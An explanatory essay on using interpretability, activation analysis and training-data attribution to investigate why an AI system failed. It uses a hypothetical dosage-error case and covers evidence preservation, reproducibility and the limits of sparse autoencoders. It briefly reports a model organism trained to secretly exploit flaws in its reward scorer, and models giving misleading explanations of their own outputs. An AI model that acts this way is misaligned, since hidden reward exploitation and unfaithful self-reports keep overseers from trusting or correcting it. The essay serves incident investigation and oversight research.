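# Interpretability and training-data attribution as evidence of why an AI system failed

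## What an investigator of an AI failure has to explain

When an AI system harms someone, an investigator has to work out why it produced the output that caused the harm. Interpretability and training-data attribution can help. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained model by reading the numbers it computes, tracing how some of them affect others, and changing them to see what follows. Training-data attribution estimates which training examples caused a model's behaviour. Researchers developed both mostly to understand and improve models, and their use as evidence after an accident is newer and much less settled.

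*Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (Baggili and Behzadan, 2019) proposed a branch of digital forensics for investigating AI failures. It said an investigation should establish the sequence of events, whether anyone acted maliciously, who is responsible and whether anyone could have prevented the failure. The first obstacle it listed was that nobody could yet explain how complex models arrive at their outputs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) said that incident analysis in AI safety was still at an early stage.

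### The dosage case

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a clinic offers its patients a chat assistant built on a language model. One patient has a prescription for 5 mg of a liquid medicine that contains 10 mg per millilitre, so the correct amount is 0.5 mL. The patient asks how much to draw into the syringe, the assistant answers "5 mL", and the patient takes 50 mg, ten times the prescribed dose.

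*Towards AI Forensics* (2020) separates whether an AI system caused an event from what triggered the system's action. The system may not have caused the event, perhaps because the patient misread "0.5" or the clinic's software dropped the leading zero before displaying it. If the logs rule out both and the model did output "5 mL", three questions remain.

The error may have come from the input. A deployed assistant usually receives far more than the patient's message, including instructions from the clinic, earlier turns of the conversation and any documents the software looked up. Perhaps the software fetched the leaflet for a weaker version of the medicine, with 1 mg per mL, for which 5 mL would have been correct.

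The investigator also has to explain what happened inside the model. It may have used the wrong leaflet, made no use of the leaflet and carried the 5 over from milligrams to millilitres, or reached 0.5 and then misplaced the decimal point. All three errors would produce the same two words on the patient's screen.

Finally, the investigator has to explain what in training made the model that way. Text about doses may contain "5 mL" very often because that is a standard medicine spoonful, or the developers may have included few examples in which an assistant checks a leaflet against a prescription.

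In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Zhang, Han and colleagues draw the same division between input, internal components and training data. Separate research communities study the three, but Zhang and colleagues argue that they share most of their techniques. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan draw on the study of human error to make a similar division in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). Their framework traces incidents to contextual factors such as a malicious prompt, cognitive errors such as a misread request, and system factors such as the training data. A single failure can have an explanation of each kind, and each points to a different repair. For example, a wrong leaflet could trigger the failure, a particular computation could produce it, and a gap in the training data could explain why the model followed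 the leaflet over the prescription.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists up through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from those below it. The list that the model computes at one layer for one token is an activation. How a layer transforms its input depends on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers. With *x* for the input and *f*⁽ˡ⁾ for the function that the weights define at layer *l*, the whole computation is

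a⁽⁰⁾ = x,  a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾).

The last layer yields a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If φₘ is the logit of token *m*, the model gives that token the probability

P(m) = exp(φₘ) / Σₖ exp(φₖ),

a formula known as the softmax. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next.

Developers train a model's weights in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token across hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant using a far smaller, chosen set of example dialogues, and then people's preferences between answers. For OLMo 2, an open model whose training stages are public, *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) puts the dialogues at roughly 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion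 in pretraining.

This process is deterministic up to the logits, and randomness enters only when a token is sampled. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) isolate that randomness with a known mathematical technique, which adds an independent random number to each logit and picks the token with the largest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which has a roughly bell-shaped curve, each token is picked with exactly its softmax probability. Once those numbers are fixed, the weights and the prompt determine the whole text.

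### One output and a tendency

The draw matters to an investigator because a model that rarely makes an error and one that usually makes it can produce the same transcript. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that at the point where the amount begins, the model gives a logit of 6.0 to "0", which would start "0.5 mL", and 3.0 to "5". Ignoring all other tokens, the softmax gives "0" a probability of about 95% and "5" about 5%. The patient got the "5", which this model would output about one time in twenty. A second model with the two logits swapped would output "5" about 95% of the time.

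Nobody can tell these models apart from the transcript alone. Running the same prompt a thousand times would distinguish them, because the first model would produce around 47 overdoses and the second around 950. The two also need different explanations. For the second model, an investigator has to explain why it nearly always gets this question wrong. For the first, the investigator has to explain why it makes the error 5% of the time and, separately, why it did so for this patient, which was partly luck. A 5% rate of tenfold overdoses is a grave defect. But removing a cause of that tendency is different from saving this particular patient, and evidence that a change would do one is not automatically evidence that it would do the other.

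### Three levels of causal claim

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to research on the insides of language models, with the rule that evidence from one level does not support a claim at the next level.

At the level of association, the investigator only observes the model. Joshi and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If a simple classifier can predict refusals from the activations at some layer, then that layer contains information about refusal. The model may not use that information, since some earlier computation could drive both the activations and the refusal. In the dosage case, a researcher might record activations over several hundred dosing prompts and find a pattern that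 appears mostly with wrong answers. This takes only recordings and labels, and the pattern may still be a by-product of the errors rather than a cause of them.

An intervention changes the prompt or the computation and compares the results. The investigator needs control over whichever is changed, and enough runs to estimate a rate. Suppose the investigator deletes the wrong leaflet from the prompt, and the logits move to 6.5 for "0" and 2.5 for "5". Overdoses would then fall from about 47 to about 18 in a thousand fresh runs. The leaflet therefore raises the rate of overdoses on this prompt, but it is not the only cause, because about 18 remain without it.

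Would this patient have received the right answer without the leaflet? That is a counterfactual question, and the fresh runs do not settle it, because each of them makes a new draw. Pearl's recipe has three steps. The investigator infers the background conditions of the actual event, makes the change, and computes the outcome with those conditions held as they were. Here the background conditions are the random numbers:

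| | Total for "0" | Total for "5" | Token output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual run (random numbers −0.2 and 3.4) | 5.8 | 6.4 | "5" |
| Same random numbers, leaflet removed | 6.3 | 5.9 | "0" |
| Actual run, had the random numbers been −0.2 and 4.6 | 5.8 | 7.6 | "5" |
| Those random numbers, leaflet removed | 6.3 | 7.1 | "5" |

The leaflet raised the odds of an overdose by the same amount with both pairs of numbers. With the first pair, this patient would not have overdosed without the leaflet, but with the second, the overdose would have happened anyway.

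If nobody saved the random numbers, the method of Ravfogel and colleagues can infer values consistent with the model's text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses this method to rewrite student essays. It recovers the numbers behind an essay, changes the target score in the prompt and generates again with the same numbers. However, software can draw from the softmax in several ways, and Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two mechanisms can match under every intervention and still give different counterfactuals. The answer for the patient therefore depends on how the clinic's system drew its tokens, which an investigator should look up rather than assume.

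### "The model confused the units"

An investigator might well write in a report that the model confused the units. This is a claim at the third and highest level of the codebook that Joshi and colleagues use to classify statements, although it sounds like a modest description. In that codebook, "predicts" and "is decodable from" mark an association, "mediates" marks an intervention effect, and "encodes", "computes" and "uses X to do Y" mark the third level. An investigator who writes that the model confused the units is claiming that it had internal representations of milligrams and millilitres, that its computation mixed them up, and that the mix-up produced this answer on this occasion.

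The transcript doesn't support that explanation over the wrong leaflet or the slipped decimal. Two edits to the prompt would help to separate the three. If the investigator changes the leaflet's strength to 2 mg per millilitre, a model that follows the leaflet should output 2.5 mL, while a model making either of the other errors should still output 5 mL. If the investigator removes the leaflet and raises the strength on the prescription to 20 mg per millilitre, the right answer becomes 0.25 mL. A model that carries the 5 across should still output 5 mL, and one that slips a decimal place should output 2.5 mL. These interventions show what the model tends to do on edited prompts. To explain the patient's own run, the investigator would have to replay it with the recorded random numbers while altering the activations thought to carry the units.

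Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims about models, which belong to the third level, as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, and they think most such claims in the literature are really intervention results in counterfactual wording. But a language model is much easier to study than a patient in a drug trial, because an investigator who has the weights, the prompt and the random numbers can rerun the same event and change one thing. That seems enough to answer a narrow question, such as whether a token would have differed if an activation had been different. A replay can show that altering certain numbers alters the dose, but the investigator needs further evidence to show that those numbers represent units and that no other set would have done the same.

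An investigator can't safely copy the wording of published research. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported, or 47% under more lenient coding. Language models did most of the annotating and agreed with one another only moderately. Joshi and colleagues also warn against taking the figure as a sign that the findings are untrustworthy. Researchers often use "encodes" as shorthand for "is decodable from", but an investigator's readers won't know that.

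Those readers are mainly safety boards and courts. A safety board investigates to prevent the accident from happening again, and it states a probable cause, meaning what most likely led to the event, without assigning blame. A court decides who is legally responsible for harm to a particular person, and its rules on expert evidence determine whether it will admit evidence based on the investigator's method.

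### Why the model's own account is not proof

Suppose the patient writes back the next day to ask what went wrong, and the assistant replies, "I'm sorry, I confused milligrams with millilitres." *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that such a reply comes from a separate computation that runs after the answer and takes the answer as input, and nothing guarantees that this computation involves whatever drove the original output. The model can build a plausible story from the conversation alone. A cause can also affect the answer without appearing in the explanation, so the leaflet may have contributed to the error even though the assistant didn't mention it.

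According to Šekrst, a machine's statement about itself is evidence for what it reports only if it is about that machine and depends on the state it reports. Her tests concern small models' claims about being conscious, so they bear only indirectly on the reasons a model gives for an action. Still, the wording of the prompt had a large effect. One version of OLMo 2 denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question, but said it was conscious in 19 of 25 when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines.

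*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is a case study closer to the confession. Six leading models misjudged writers' ages, and after learning the truth they blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. But the model that described its own bias most fluently was also the one most affected by it.

Self-explanations do carry information about how a model tends to behave. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help a second model predict how the first will answer related questions. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the second model's wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models for edits to an input that would change their own answers, and larger models did this more reliably, with a correlation of 0.87. But knowing how a model tends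 to behave is different from knowing what caused one output, and even strong models still give misleading explanations. In a dilemma about pedestrians, Claude Opus 4.5 justified its choice with the kind of reason that fails when the pedestrians' genders are swapped.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking a model for reasons can change its decision, so a rerun in which the assistant must justify its dose no longer repeats the incident. Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is somewhat better evidence than an apology written afterwards, because the model computes its answer with that reasoning as input, though the model may not have relied on it.

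The investigator can easily check the apology in the dosage case by giving the same conversation, including the complaint, to an unrelated model and asking it what went wrong. If that model also apologises for mixing up milligrams and millilitres, the first model's account could have come from the transcript alone, so it is not evidence of what happened inside that model.

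## Preserving the model, the run and the training data

An investigator can rerun the dosage conversation only if somebody has kept the model, its full input and a record of how the software sampled each token. Some of that material disappears within seconds of the answer, and the rest may remain for years on the servers of a company that doesn't want to share it.

### What to save first

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank evidence by how soon it disappears. The contents of the processors' memory come first, then the assembled prompt, the logs and the document stores, and last the model's files and training history. They advise investigators to collect the shortest-lived evidence they can access first.

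I think the investigator should ask the provider to keep the model's weights before doing anything else. Weights last longer than logs, but a provider can replace the model behind a product without telling its customers, and most of the other evidence is of little use without the old version. The request takes only one message.

| Evidence, most urgent first | What an investigator cannot do without it |
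|---|---|
| Exact weights, and the tokenizer that splits text into tokens | Read activations, trace the computation or test a change to it |
| System prompt and scaffolding (the software that assembles the model's input and passes on its output) | Rebuild the input, or rule out that the software dropped a decimal point |
| Every token the model read and wrote, including hidden reasoning | Recompute activations, or resample from a chosen point |
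| Sampling settings and random seeds | Estimate the error rate as deployed, or say whether this patient could have had another answer |
| Tool outputs, retrieved documents and a copy of the files the model could use | Replay an agent's actions, or test what happens without a document |
| Software and hardware versions | Explain why a rerun gives slightly different numbers |
| Training data, in the order the model saw it | Search for copied text, or estimate which examples caused the behaviour |
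| Reinforcement-learning rollouts and their scores | Find out whether training rewarded the behaviour |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Find out when in training the behaviour appeared |

A seed is the starting value from which software generates random numbers. Rollouts are the attempts a model makes at a task during reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which developers score each attempt and adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training.

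The "exact weights" are the model file used to produce the answer. Some providers serve a compressed copy of a model, or route requests among several models, so the product's name doesn't identify the file. A screenshot is a poor substitute for the token record because it leaves out most of the input and any reasoning the software didn't show the patient.

The documents may change faster than anything else in the dosage case. If the clinic corrects its leaflet database the morning after the overdose, the investigator can no longer test whether the wrong leaflet mattered. The problem is worse for agents, because they act through other software. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, an essay on investigating why models take harmful actions, lists the message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum needed for a replay. Even those may not be enough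 if the agent used live outside services, which could respond differently the next day. The essay suggests using a language model to simulate the missing responses. That would help investigators explore explanations, but any conclusion would depend partly on how good the simulation was.

Usually no single party holds everything on the list. The clinic probably has the prompts, logs and leaflets, the model's developer has the weights and training data, and a regulator may start with only the transcript. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider the clinic's position the most common, and note that there is no standard procedure for getting a developer to disclose the rest.

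The training evidence is also scattered. In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) catalogued the traces left by each stage of building an AI system, and they advise investigators to search every stage regardless of where the fault seems to lie. They list raw and partly processed data separately from the finished dataset, along with the programs that converted one into the other. The distinction matters because developers sometimes alter examples during training, so the version used in training may never have existed as a file. In that case the investigator also needs the program that altered the examples and its random seed. If a supplier adapted an existing model for clinics, the original is also worth saving, because running the dosage prompt on both would show whether the adaptation introduced the error.

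### Recomputing activations

Operators don't need to record activations while a model is in service, because an investigator can recompute them later by feeding the saved tokens through the saved weights. Recording them at the time would take an enormous amount of space. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens and a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation, at 2 bytes a number, the sum is

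100,000 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 131 GB.

The tokens take about 0.4 MB at 4 bytes each. A service with a million such conversations a day would produce 131 petabytes of activations and 0.4 terabytes of tokens. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take about 140 GB, but the operator needs to keep only one copy of each version.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun include activations among the evidence that is closest to the event but that systems rarely save. Losing them is less serious for a language model with a good token log, because an investigator can recompute them by feeding the logged tokens back into the model. The investigator should not let the model generate the tokens again, because a rerun that picks even one different token produces a different conversation from that point on.

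Investigators cannot recompute a model's activations if its weights are gone or if the operator logged only part of the input. For example, software often shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limit. If it saved only the full conversation, nobody knows exactly what the model read. Even with the weights and the exact input, the recomputed activations may differ slightly from the originals.

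### Why a rerun can give different numbers

Computers store floating-point numbers with limited precision, so the order in which the numbers are added can affect the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the engineer Horace He, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0 because rounding discards the 0.1, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1.

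Horace He argues that batching is the main reason the same input can produce different outputs. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch changes how the chip divides up its sums. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a patient's answer can vary with the number of other people using the service. He considers a common earlier explanation, that a graphics chip's many processors finish in a different order each time, mostly wrong. When he repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, the results were identical down to the last bit.

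He measured the effect on a large open model, Qwen3-235B, by giving it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. He set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero, so the model always took its highest-scoring token. The 1,000 runs still produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

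Rounding can change which token is chosen only when two tokens are almost tied. In the dosage case, which uses invented numbers, "5" beat "0" by 0.6 after the software added its random numbers, and a rounding difference is very unlikely to be that large. The risk is greater in a long answer or an agent's run, which may contain many near-ties before the harmful step.

Saving the seed does not remove the problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed fixes the random draws but has no effect on the numerical differences. Horace He rewrote the operations so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The change slowed the server, however. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the ordinary software, 55 seconds on the first reproducible version and 42 seconds after some improvement.

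LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used serving program, built on this work. Later measurements suggest that reproducibility can greatly reduce a busy server's output. *CoRun* (2026) found that reproducible operations cut a server's maximum text output by up to 74%. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed reproducibility slowed down its whole batch and cut output by 56%.

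Both papers propose methods with less overhead. *CoRun* pads batches to a fixed shape, because for most operations a token's result doesn't change when the token moves around inside a batch of the same shape. *LLM-42* generates text the fast way, then checks it and goes back wherever it differs from the reproducible result. *Vosti* (2026) argues that fixing the arithmetic isn't enough. Servers also read long prompts in pieces, reuse stored results from earlier requests and use a faster method to draft tokens that the main model accepts or rejects, and each of these can change the numbers. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reported no known equivalent fix that had been evaluated for image generators.

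*LLM-42* suggests that the overhead may be why operators mostly use reproducible inference for debugging and verification. For now, most investigators should expect a close but not exact replay. They can run the recorded tokens at several batch sizes and check whether their conclusion changes. *CoRun*'s result also suggests that an operator could log the size of each batch, so that investigators could recreate it with dummy requests instead of other patients' messages, though this would need testing. Hardware and software versions still matter, because even He's reproducible operations can give different results on another chip or software release.

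### Who has to keep the evidence

The European Union's AI Act, US court rules and one developer's own promise each cover part of the list, on very different dates.

| Duty | Whom it binds | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems in the EU | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
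| Report serious incidents, and tell the authorities before altering the system | Providers of high-risk systems in the EU | Nominally 2 August 2026 |
| Retain data when the EU's AI Office orders it | Companies that the AI Office supervises | In force since 27 July 2026 |
| Preserve electronic evidence when a lawsuit is likely | Parties to civil cases in US federal courts | Current sanctions rule since 1 December 2015 |
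| Keep the weights of released models | Anthropic, by its own promise | 4 November 2025 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, set the two later dates. If the clinic's assistant counts as a medical device that needs outside approval, the logging duty won't apply to it until August 2028. Six months is also a short time to keep logs when a patient may take a year to connect an injury with the software. The Act's 2024 text describes the logs by their purpose, such as spotting risks, so a provider might comply without saving every token.

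The European Commission's published text of Article 73 bars a provider from investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes without first informing the authorities. The provider may want to correct the assistant immediately to protect other patients. The rule delays this only briefly, because the provider can copy the faulty version, notify the authority and then repair the live one. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the reporting deadline as 15 days after the company learns of the incident, or 10 if it may have caused a death.

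Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, and the amendments did not change that date. But the article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply before December 2027, so an authority probably could not enforce it until then. The 2024 text also leaves most injuries from medical devices to the separate reporting rules for those devices, so Article 73 might never cover the overdose.

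The 2026 amendments give the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, a more direct power to order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to assess compliance with the Act. The Office can fine a company that disobeys the order. However, it mainly supervises systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. If the clinic's supplier built the assistant on an unrelated company's model, a national authority would normally be responsible instead.

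In the United States, the duty to preserve evidence generally begins once a party can reasonably expect a lawsuit. The party's lawyers then issue a litigation hold, an instruction to stop routine deletion. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when electronic information is lost because a party did not take reasonable steps to keep it, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. A judge can order whatever is needed to cure the harm to the other side. The judge can impose the harshest sanctions, such as telling the jury to presume that the lost information was unfavourable or deciding the case outright, only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. State courts have their own rules.

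The condition about replacement fits language models well. A developer that deletes recorded activations but keeps the weights and tokens has probably lost nothing that matters, because an expert can recompute the activations. Its position is much worse if it overwrites the weights after the patient's lawyer has written to it.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic went further than the law requires by promising to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The steps went beyond anything the blogger thezvi had seen at other AI labs, according to *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. Anthropic's stated reasons were safety, research, users'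 attachment to particular models and the models' possible welfare, but not the need for evidence after accidents. The promise does not mention training data or checkpoints, so an investigator could read and trace an old Claude model but might be unable to find out what in training made it behave as it did. The promise would also end with the company, though injured people might especially need evidence from a developer that has gone bankrupt.

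### Objections, and how custody could answer them

Patients tell a medical assistant things they wouldn't want a stranger to read, and keeping the logs longer exposes more of this information to a leak. In May 2025, in the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a US magistrate judge ordered the company to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. Users who had nothing to do with the dispute lost control over their own conversations. The duty to keep new logs ended that September.

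*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that incident reports contain redacted logs while developers keep fuller records for investigators. It also suggests keeping records longer where incidents are more likely or more severe, which would include dosing advice. Redacting a patient's name changes the tokens and every activation after them. A redacted transcript is fine for a public report but can't be used for an exact replay, so somebody has to keep the original under seal.

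Developers also object that their weights, prompts and training data are trade secrets. The EU's amendments let a company under investigation see the AI Office's file only on terms that protect other people's business secrets, and the Office can use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act. The patient's lawyer would probably have to ask a court for the same material separately.

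Another reason to protect the weights is that anyone who copies them can run the model. Each copy in an investigator's office is another target for thieves. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists theft of weights among the breaches that developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report within five days. The safest arrangement is probably to keep the weights on the developer's machines and have outside experts run their tests there, taking away only the results.

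Training data is harder to preserve, because a licence may expire or a person may have a legal right to have their data erased. Storage is less of a problem, since the 4 trillion tokens behind OLMo 2 would take about 16 terabytes at 4 bytes each. A developer who can't keep the data could keep a manifest listing each document's source, its place in the training order and its hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. Staeves and colleagues point out that raw data may survive with any party involved in acquiring it, and the hash would confirm that a recovered copy is the right one. But nobody can search a hash for the phrase "5 mL" or use it to estimate how the missing document affected the model.

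The chain of custody, a record of who had access to a piece of evidence, when and why, also relies on hashes. Digital files need more protection than physical objects because, as *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, someone can alter them without leaving a visible trace. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend hashing and signing both the weights and the datasets. However, the developer usually holds these files and may also be the defendant. Some researchers have proposed shared ledgers that no single party controls. According to *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, many such proposals are never used outside the laboratory, because they are complex and add little when the custodian still has to prove its integrity to an outsider.

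More simply, the developer could send the hashes to a court or regulator as soon as it learns of the overdose. The hashes reveal no trade secrets, and they would expose any later change to the files. An access log would still be needed to find out who made the change.

Even a perfect chain of custody starts on the day of the deposit, so it can't prove that the file the developer deposited is the one that answered the patient. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this kind of proof model-version attestation and list it as an open problem. If the developer's interface returns the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote, the clinic could save those probabilities as its own evidence, using about 4 bytes a token. An expert could later run the recorded conversation through the deposited weights and compare the probabilities. Rounding should shift them only slightly, but a substantially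 different model should change them visibly.

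## Reading a model's activations

With the saved weights and tokens, an investigator can recompute every activation behind the "5 mL" answer. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation produces 655,360 unlabeled numbers for a single token. Researchers have three main ways to turn these numbers into something a person can read.

| Method | What it needs | What its training rewards | What the investigator gets | Main weakness |
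|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations that somebody has already labelled | Correct labels | The probability that one named thing is present | Finds only what somebody thought to look for |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | A very large set of unlabelled activations | Rebuilding each activation from a few features | A list of active features | Somebody has to label the features afterwards, and the labels can mislead |
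| Natural language autoencoder | Unlabelled activations and two copies of the model | Text from which the activation can be rebuilt | A few paragraphs of English | Fluent text with false details |

### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher fits to the activations of a finished model. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) defines it as a freshly fitted linear decoder, and "linear" means that it only takes a weighted sum. For an activation *a*, the probe computes

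p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b))),

where *w* holds one weight for each number in the activation and *b* is a constant. The researcher labels some examples, with y = 1 if they have a certain property and y = 0 if they don't, and adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

This loss is small when *p* is close to 1 for the examples with the property and close to 0 for the rest.

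In the dosage case, a researcher could write 200 prompts with a leaflet for the 1 mg per mL medicine and 200 with a leaflet for the 10 mg per mL one. The researcher would record the activation just before each dose and fit a probe to tell the two sets apart. If the probe gave the patient's conversation a probability of, say, 0.97 for the weaker medicine, the wrong strength could be read from the model's activations when it chose the dose.

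That result depends on the choice of the 400 prompts. If the weaker medicine in them was always a children's syrup, the probe may have learned to detect children. A probe with 8,192 weights can also label 400 examples perfectly even if the labels are random, so only its accuracy on new prompts is useful evidence.

### Sparse autoencoders

SAEs propose features without labeled examples, so they can help an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They assumed that a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and that these directions overlap slightly, which lets the model represent more concepts than an activation has numbers.

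An SAE has two layers. The first computes how active each feature *i* is, and the second adds up the active features' directions *dᵢ* to rebuild the activation:

fᵢ(a) = max(0, eᵢ·a + cᵢ),  â = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(a) dᵢ.

Training adjusts *e*, *c*, *b* and *d* to minimise the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(a) ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises active features, so training favours using only a few features to describe each activation. The coefficient λ balances the two terms.

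The largest SAE had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. No feature accounts for the rest, so the labels don't describe it. About 65% of the 34 million features were "dead", meaning they were never active over a sample of 10 million tokens.

### How a feature gets its label, and how the label misleads

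The SAE's features have no names, so researchers label one by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues showed the top 20 passages for each feature they discussed, including one that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. They also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well the proposed description matched the activating text. They chose features that were easy to interpret and did not present them as typical.

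People can find a pattern in most sets of top passages. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an older language model. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-passage sets for single numbers in the activation and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of random sentences. For one of the numbers, three collections of text led to three confident but contradictory descriptions. An investigator should therefore also check a label against passages that activate the feature weakly, and against a different collection of text.

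Researchers often test a feature's label by asking a language model to predict from it where the feature will be active. In a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 on this test, and SAEs whose feature directions stayed frozen at their random starting values scored 0.87. A good label score is therefore weak evidence that the SAE found something the model uses. Training an SAE does have some benefit, because the frozen SAEs did clearly worse on some other tests, such as controlling how GPT-2 small, an early language model, works out which name completes a sentence.

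Other researchers have trained SAEs on models with random weights, which have learned nothing. On one common benchmark, the SAE from the random model scored higher than the SAE from the trained one. Shi and colleagues note, however, that the benchmark's developers warned against reading much into this, because the two scores had different starting points. In chess-playing models, where researchers know which facts about the board to look for, SAEs from trained models did far better than SAEs from random ones. An investigator can run the same control by checking whether a copy of the model with random weights also yields a feature that seems to explain the incident.

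Labels can also be too broad. An SAE feature labelled "words starting with S" may be inactive on a word that starts with S because a narrower feature is active instead. This is called absorption, and it happens because it lowers the penalty in the loss above. Suppose the perpendicular unit vectors d₁ and d₂ are the directions for "starts with S" and the word "short", and the activation for "short" is d₁ + d₂. If both features are active at strength 1, the penalty is 2λ. If the narrow feature instead takes the direction d₁ + d₂ and the broad one stays off, the reconstruction is just as accurate, but the penalty falls to √2λ, or about 1.41λ.

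Chanin and colleagues found this in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The feature for words starting with S did not activate on "short". When they deleted the narrow "short" feature, the model's logit for the right letter fell by more than 6 relative to the wrong letters, while deleting any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. The model was using information about the first letter even though the S feature was off. In the dosage case, an inactive "millilitres" feature would therefore be poor evidence that the model had no representation of millilitres.

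A larger SAE may also split one concept into many features. Shi and colleagues describe artificial data with only two true features, where an SAE with 1,000 features could achieve a lower loss than the best SAE with two. In GPT-2 small, a simple yes-or-no fact about word order was spread over at least ten features, so an investigator who looked at one feature would see only a fraction of the cases.

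The data used to train the SAE also matters. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes earlier audits of a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known fault. Its developers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about flaws in the system that scores its answers, and the model secretly exploited those flaws. AI agents could uncover this with an SAE whose training data included the documents, but not with one trained without them. SAEs may therefore be least reliable for rare material, which is likely to matter in an unusual accident.

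Two SAEs trained on the same data can also learn different features if they start from different random values. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that often fewer than half of the features stay the same. Shi and colleagues found that 94% of the features in one small SAE had a close match in another. The difference probably depends partly on the size of the SAEs and on how researchers define a match. Barez and colleagues also say that frequent, clear features tend to be stable, while rare ones vary. An investigator who relies on a single feature should train a second SAE to check whether the feature reappears.

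### The 2025 results against SAEs, and the replies

In 2025 several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods, and the simpler methods usually did better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March that linear probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful requests, and it moved much of its effort away from SAEs. Wu and colleagues found that probes and other methods fitted to labelled examples detected 500 concepts in two Gemma models better than SAE features did. They also tried to steer the models towards each concept by adding its direction to the activations. On a scale from 0 to 2, SAE features scored 0.165, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

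Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions that might favour SAEs, such as very few labelled examples or many wrong labels. Probes that used SAE features did worse on average than ordinary probes in every condition, although they did better on some datasets.

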